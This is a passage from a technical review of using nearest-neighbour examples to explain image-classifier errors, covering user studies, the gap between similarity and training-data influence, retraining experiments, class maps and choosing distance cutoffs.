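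Ford and Keane compared distances for 50 correct and 50 wrong predictions. On average, ordinary neighbours were 4.92 from the test image and 5.55 from the class prototype. The selected examples were farther from the test image, at 6.87, but closer to the prototype, at 4.14. These are Euclidean distances, probably between the images' pixels, since the prototype is itself an image.

They then asked 98 people to rate 36 predictions, half of them wrong, on a five-point scale where higher meant more likely correct.

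| Measure | Ordinary neighbours | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of wrong predictions | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Mean rating of correct predictions | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Right judgements | 65% | 70% |
| False judgements | 21% | 17% |
| Seconds per prediction | 15.7 | 12.9 |

The judgements don't add up to 100%, presumably because some people chose the middle of the scale. The selected examples made people more doubtful of wrong predictions and left their view of correct ones almost unchanged. This is better than the result of the probable-class study, where people also rejected more correct predictions, but the effect is modest. The paper doesn't give the share of wrong predictions that people rejected, so the ratings are the only result split by correctness.

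A farther example can be more useful because the nearest ones can make a wrong prediction look right. Suppose a classifier calls a husky a malamute. An ordinary search within the malamute class returns the malamutes that look most like this husky, and several hundred photographs will usually include a few close matches. These are poor examples for showing how the breeds differ. Three typical malamutes would be farther from the test image, and the viewer would have a better chance of noticing that the husky doesn't belong with them.

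The figures of 4.92 and 6.87 come from two ways of choosing examples for the same test images, so they don't mean that a large distance is a good sign. An error detector compares different test images and chooses their neighbours in the same way each time. Ford and Keane also averaged over right and wrong predictions, so their distances can't show whether the wrong ones lay farther from their neighbours. The method would need changes before anyone could try it on ordinary photographs, because the digits are small, clean and centred, while a median image of 500 dogs in different poses would be a blur.

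### Neighbours from a vision transformer

All of these user studies used convolutional networks. However, Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and colleagues (*Keypoint Counting Classifiers*, 2025) tested people on explanations from a frozen ViT, DINOv2, and measured how many errors the participants caught.

Their classifier divides a bird into segments and represents each one by the average of the ViT's patch vectors inside it. A segment of the test image matches a segment of a prototype image if each is the other's nearest neighbour by cosine similarity. The classifier predicts the class with the most matches and shows the viewer dots on the matching points. The study compared this with KMEx, which copies the label of the nearest prototype and shows that image with a heatmap, and with the convolutional PIP-Net, which shows boxes around matching parts.

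The 51 participants knew a fair amount about AI but little about birds. They judged three predictions for each method without seeing class names.

| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, matching boxes | 77.9% | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| KMEx, nearest prototype | 85.7% | 35.5% | 60.6% |
| Keypoint counting | 88.2% | 35.1% | 61.6% |

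The three averages are almost the same. Participants found the keypoints easier to understand than PIP-Net's boxes and rated their quality highest of the three, even for wrong predictions, but did not catch more errors with them.

In the KMEx study, which bears most directly on nearest neighbours in a ViT's embedding space, people accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong predictions. That figure comes from about 76 answers, which leaves a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and from only six misclassified images. No group judged predictions without an explanation, so the study can't show whether seeing the nearest prototype led people to accept more errors than they otherwise would have. It also doesn't report how far away the prototypes were.

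### What people see and what a distance would add

None of these experiments gave participants a numerical distance, so they show how people judge resemblance, not how people would use a distance score. Perceived resemblance can easily differ from embedding distance. To someone who doesn't know terns, every Caspian tern looks like a good match for an elegant tern, however close or far its embedding is. A distance score could reveal the difference, but viewers couldn't interpret a raw value such as 35.7 without something to compare it to. It might help to tell them that the distance is greater than for 95% of correct predictions.

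People also know things that the embedding may not contain. In the 2021 experiment, the classifier made some of its ImageNet errors with at least 80% confidence. A confidence cutoff would have accepted most of these, but people rejected 43% of them without neighbours and 45% with them. For dog breeds, people rejected 26% without neighbours and 19% with them. People could overrule a confident classifier fairly often when they knew the objects themselves, and seeing the neighbours helped little.

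The 2021 experiment provides some evidence on how people use a number, because it showed participants the softmax confidence. On dog breeds, in the realistic mix of images, participants who had only the confidence to help them made the right decision 76.5% of the time, six points less than if they had accepted every prediction. On ImageNet they reached 84.8%, about seven points more than by accepting every prediction, but there they could also rely on their own knowledge.

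The same might happen with distance, especially since it has mostly been worse than confidence at detecting errors. An experiment could test this by showing all participants the same neighbours and confidence, giving half of them the distance as a percentile as well, and counting how many wrong predictions each group rejects and how many correct ones it accepts.

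## What neighbours can say about the cause of an error

People who know that a prediction is wrong may look up its neighbours to find out why. Suppose a ViT labels a husky as a malamute, and the nearest training image is a malamute on snow. The search shows only that the two images are similar, meaning that the model gives them nearly the same embedding. It does not show influence, which would require the prediction to have been different without that training image. It also does not show whether the prediction is justified, in the sense that the husky image gives good reason to believe the label.

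*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for text. It retrieves the training data whose representations are most similar to that of the model's output. It does not claim that these data influenced the output, because that would require estimating how the output would change if the model were retrained without them.

### A close neighbour with almost no influence

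Simple arithmetic shows how similarity and influence can come apart. Suppose the ViT is frozen and only its classification layer was trained. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, show that for a linear layer, the effect of a small training step on image x′ on the prediction for image x is proportional to

(r · r′) × (x · x′)

The second factor is the similarity of the embeddings. In the first factor, r is the classifier's probabilities minus the label, which is encoded as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. For the test image, the predicted class is used as the label.

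This invented example has two classes, and all embeddings have length one. The classifier gives the husky a 0.60 probability of being a malamute.

| Training image, labelled "malamute" | Similarity to the husky | Probability of "malamute" | r · r′ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malamute on snow (nearest neighbour) | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| Husky with the wrong label | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

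The mislabelled husky has over 400 times the effect of the nearest neighbour, because the classifier already fits the nearest neighbour almost perfectly and has little left to learn from it. So the model does represent the test image and the malamute on snow as alike, but that malamute has almost no influence on the prediction, and the prediction isn't justified either, since the dog is a husky. (The formula describes one small step at the end of training. The malamute may have mattered more earlier on.)

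Influence can also be positive or negative, whereas distance has no sign. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) estimated the influence of training images on a ViT-B/16 that classifies food. Some training images of gyoza and apple pie looked similar to a photograph of a samosa but had negative influence, meaning they made the correct prediction less likely.

Influential images can also make poor explanations. Hanawa and colleagues tested influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, the effect of removing a training image, on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The image with the highest estimated influence had the predicted label only 10% of the time, the same as picking at random. The same few images, which had unusually large gradients, kept ranking highest. These estimates can be inaccurate for neural networks, so removing images and retraining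 is the more direct test of their influence.

### Removing close neighbours and retraining

In *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) searched for the smallest number of training images, up to 1,280, whose removal would make a model misclassify a given test image. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they ranked the training images of its true class by similarity to it, removed the most similar, retrained a ResNet-9 and checked whether it now misclassified the test image.

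The similarities came from a separate ResNet-18 trained without labels using a method called MoCo. To compare embeddings, the researchers trained a linear classifier to distinguish the test image from every training image of its class, which gives more weight to the test image's unusual features.

They compared this with two methods designed to estimate influence. TRAK uses gradients from several trained copies of the classifier. Datamodels trains thousands of classifiers on random subsets of the training set and estimates how the output depends on which images were included.

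| Ranking method | Models used | Misclassified after fewer than 500 removals | Misclassified after up to 1,280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar images (MoCo) | 1 | 23% | 55% |
| TRAK | 20 | 16% | 28% |
| Datamodels | 10,000 | 23% | 31% |

Similar images clearly matter as a group, and finding them this way takes far less computation. But 500 images are a tenth of a CIFAR-10 class, and in 77% of cases the search found no smaller set. The five neighbours that a viewer usually sees are therefore unlikely to be decisive in most cases. Datamodels also did better than similarity when it used 300,000 models, even though the images it selected looked less alike, so something besides visual similarity must contribute to influence.

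The ImageNet test used 30 images and a ResNet-18. Removing fewer than 16 similar images was enough for four of them, and removing fewer than 130 was enough for 16 of them. An average ImageNet class has about 1,280 training images.

Changing labels had a much stronger effect than removing images. Singla and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 training images most similar to each test image and relabelled them with the classifier's second choice for that test image. Relabelling fewer than 30 images was enough to change the prediction for 47% of the test images. Wrong labels on close neighbours are therefore a plausible cause of errors, even where removing the same images would not change the prediction.

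Searching for influential images was less efficient with embeddings from a ResNet-9 trained with labels, as the classifier was, than with embeddings from a ResNet-9 trained with MoCo. Closeness in the classifier's own kind of embedding was therefore a weaker sign of influence than closeness in the MoCo model's. Embeddings from ViTs pretrained on ImageNet without labels also worked well, but the classifier was still the ResNet-9.

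In these results, removing a quarter of a class could make the classifier less likely to predict that class whichever images are removed, and the main comparison has no random removals to control for this. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes a stricter test, which uses 100 test images that classifiers from five training runs all got right and includes random removals from the same class. The test retrains three times after each removal because a prediction can change by chance from one run to the next. *MAGIC* (2025) avoids this variation by estimating how one particular trained model would have behaved if certain images had been left out of its training.

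Similarity has been a worse guide to training influence for image generators. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), general-purpose image encoders retrieved plausible training images, such as skateboarding scenes for a generated skateboarder, but did relatively poorly when tested by removing the retrieved images from the training data. A plausible match was therefore not good evidence that a training image had influenced the output.

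Near-duplicates can make an image's nearest neighbour also the training image that most influenced its prediction, or they can hide influence. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) trained 1,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 images and found that, for one image, the most influential other image was almost a copy of it. But if the training set held five such copies, removing one would have little effect because the other four would remain. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, note that methods that score training examples one by one ignore this redundancy. Removal tests should therefore remove groups of similar images as well as single ones.

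There is little evidence of this kind for ViTs. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) removes all the images of one animal and measures how much worse a linear probe on a ViT's embeddings becomes at recognising a biological concept. Only the probe is retrained, so this tests the animal's influence on the probe, not on the embedding. The same limit applies to any classifier on a frozen ViT, because deleting an image from the task's training set does not undo the effects of pretraining.

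These experiments on classifiers also mostly test what it takes to make a correct prediction wrong. Explaining an error requires doing the reverse, by removing malamutes near the misclassified husky and checking whether the classifier then gets it right.

The effect of deleting a neighbour is easy to check for a classifier that copies its nearest neighbour's label, because nothing has to be retrained. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) uses this shortcut for text. For the deer that IDEAL misclassified as a horse, the nearest prototypes were two horses and then a dog. Deleting both horses would change the prediction to "dog". The horses determined which wrong label the deer got, but the prediction would still be wrong without them because no deer prototype is close enough.

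### Class maps

A class map shows how far each image lies from its own class and how strongly the classifier favours another class. In *Class maps for visualizing classification results*, Raymaekers, Rousseeuw and Hubert (2021) draw one map per class, with a point for every image labelled with that class.

The vertical axis is the probability of the alternative class, or PAC:

PAC = p_alt / (p_label + p_alt)

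Here p_label is the classifier's probability for the labelled class and p_alt is its highest probability for any other class. If an image labelled "cat" gets 0.2 for cat and 0.6 for dog, PAC is 0.75. Any value above 0.5 means the prediction differs from the label.

The horizontal axis shows farness, the share of the class expected to lie no farther from the class than this image does. A farness of 0.99 means the image is farther out than 99% of its class. Images with a farness above 0.99 for every class count as outliers, though Raymaekers and colleagues stress that the user can choose another cutoff.

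A class map needs the correct label, so it can help explain known errors but can't detect new ones. It also measures distance to the labelled class, whereas absolute distance uses the nearest training image of any class. A husky image embedded deep among malamute images would have a small absolute distance but a large farness from "husky".

*Silhouettes and quasi residual plots for neural nets and tree-based classifiers* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2022) applies the method to a ResNet-56 that classified 94% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. It uses the Mahalanobis distance between an image's ten class scores, before softmax, and the average scores for a class. These are some of the images the paper discusses.

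| Label | Prediction | What the image shows | Outlier for every class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | ship | an airplane and a ship | no |
| airplane | bird | an airplane that looks like a bird | no |
| airplane | ship | three seaplanes | two of the three |
| airplane | airplane | an unusual angle, with a city behind | yes |
| cat | ship | a cat in a blue container | yes |
| cat | cat | two images dominated by other objects | yes |

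The network misclassified the airplane that looks like a bird, even though the image is at an ordinary distance from at least one class. The airplane above the city is an outlier that the network classified correctly. The seaplanes are perhaps the most useful case, because the three errors seem to have a similar cause but fall on both sides of the cutoff.

Another image labelled "cat" had a very high farness and the highest PAC on the map. It showed a frog, as the network had predicted, so the label was wrong. The image was easy to find among hundreds of errors only because the map measures distance from the label's class. A search for the nearest training image might well have returned a frog at a short distance, which would not have marked the image as unusual.

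Raymaekers and Rousseeuw observe that images with a higher PAC tended to have a higher farness, and suggest that unusual images caused more of the network's errors than random labels did. This is weak evidence, because PAC and farness are both computed from the same ten scores. An image with a high score for "dog" and a low one for "cat" will have a high PAC on the cat map and will also tend to lie far from the average cat, regardless of why the network preferred "dog".

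Patterns among many errors can be more informative than any single error. Raymaekers and colleagues used a simpler statistical classifier on handwritten digits and noticed a cluster of 104 ones that it had misclassified as twos. Most had a horizontal line at the bottom, a writing style that the classifier did not recognise as a one.

### Four kinds of error and how to test them

The same idea can be adapted to nearest neighbours in a ViT. An error is "near" if the distance to its nearest neighbour is within the normal range for correct predictions, and "far" otherwise. Its neighbours "agree" if most of them have the predicted label. The causes below are hypotheses, and no study has measured how often each one is right.

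| Error | Plausible causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Near, neighbours agree | wrong label on the test image or its neighbours; look-alike classes; shared background; an embedding that has lost the difference | relabel all the images; replace the background; search in another model's embedding |
| Near, neighbours disagree | badly placed class boundary; overlapping or very fine classes; a mislabelled image with a strong influence | retrain the classification layer; check its accuracy on similar images; relabel influential images |
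| Far, neighbours agree | too few training images of this pose or setting; a class missing from the label set; shared background | collect such images and retrain; replace the background |
| Far, neighbours disagree | damaged image; several objects; very unusual object | crop to the object; use a cleaner photograph; retrain several times |

The categories mainly help people decide what to check first, since some causes appear in more than one row. If the husky called a malamute has ten close neighbours, all labelled as malamutes and photographed on snow, relabelling is the easiest first check. People who know the breeds should label the husky and its neighbours without seeing the prediction. If they call the dog a malamute, the prediction was probably correct and the original label wrong. If they disagree with each other, the photograph may not show enough to tell the breeds apart. If they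 call it a husky but also call some of its neighbours huskies, the training labels are the likely problem.

If all the labels are correct, the snow may have caused the error. To test this, someone could edit the image to put the same dog on a lawn and run the classifier again. If it now predicts "husky", the snow probably contributed. But editing can disturb any prediction, so they should also try the same edit on correctly classified dogs. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) offers a way to choose what to edit. Its maps, tested on a ResNet-18, highlight the regions of influential training images that matter for a given test image.

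To test whether the neighbours influenced the error, one could remove the 50 nearest malamutes from the training set and retrain ten times, then do the same with 50 random malamutes removed instead. If the classifier recognised the husky in eight of the ten runs without the nearest malamutes but only two of the ten without the random ones, that would be good evidence that the nearby malamutes helped cause the error, though it wouldn't show whether the snow in their images or their fur was responsible.

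Collecting data to test the cause of a far error needs a similar control. Adding 200 photographs of huskies taken from above might correct the prediction just because the classifier has seen more huskies. Training a second copy of the classifier with 200 ordinary husky photographs instead would show whether the viewpoint mattered.

When an image's close neighbours have labels that differ from the prediction, those labels can help show where the error arose. If a misclassified husky's neighbours are all huskies, the embedding has put it in the right place and the error probably comes from the classification layer. If they are a mixture of breeds, retraining that layer may only replace this error with others.

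### Choosing a cutoff for one model, layer and dataset

Whether an error counts as near or far depends on the distances typical of correct predictions. A distance of 0.40 is ordinary if 95% of correct predictions are within 0.50, but large if 95% are within 0.30. The same image could be at 0.40 in two layers of a ViT and count as near in one layer and far in the other.

Neighbour agreement also depends on the layer. Hanawa and colleagues used a MobileNetV2, a convolutional network, to classify CIFAR-10 images with 89% accuracy. When they searched its last hidden layer by Euclidean distance, all ten nearest neighbours had the predicted label for 98% of test images. The figure was 64% when they searched all its hidden layers together. For a smaller convolutional network, it was 30% even in the last layer. A single disagreeing neighbour would therefore be a rare warning in MobileNetV2's last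 layer but normal in the smaller network's.

Setting the cutoff at a percentile puts distances on a common scale, but doesn't make the results equally reliable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) tested nearest-neighbour distance, among other methods, on ResNet-18 classifiers, with the cutoff set to accept 95% of ordinary images. On average, nearest-neighbour distance also accepted 24% of outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 53% for a CIFAR-100 classifier. The reliability of a percentile cutoff could also vary when it is used to detect errors, though these figures are only for outliers.

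The cutoff should therefore come from labelled images the model was not trained on, and be computed with the same layer, distance measure and set of stored images as in normal use. Separate cutoffs for each class would be better, because some classes vary more than others. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a 95% cutoff for one class would depend on its two or three most distant images.

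### Close errors that are not reasonable mistakes

An error with close neighbours can look like an understandable mistake, especially when they all have the predicted label, but that agreement can mean little. With Hanawa and colleagues' MobileNetV2, about 11 in 100 test images were misclassified, but only about two in 100 had any disagreement among their ten neighbours. At least nine of the 11 errors therefore had ten neighbours that agreed with the wrong prediction. Seeing all ten neighbours agree with a prediction would raise the chance that it is right from 89% to at most about 91%.

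The neighbours may not even show the same kind of object. In another test, Hanawa and colleagues divided CIFAR-10's ten classes at random into two groups of five and trained the network to tell the groups apart. For correctly classified images, the nearest neighbour by cosine similarity in the last hidden layer came from the same original class only 32% of the time, against 20% by chance. Using all hidden layers together raised the figure to 71%, so the network encoded information about the objects that was mostly not reflected in its last hidden layer.

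To find out whether a close error was a reasonable mistake, one could show the image, without the prediction or the neighbours, to people who know the classes and see whether they make the same mistake.
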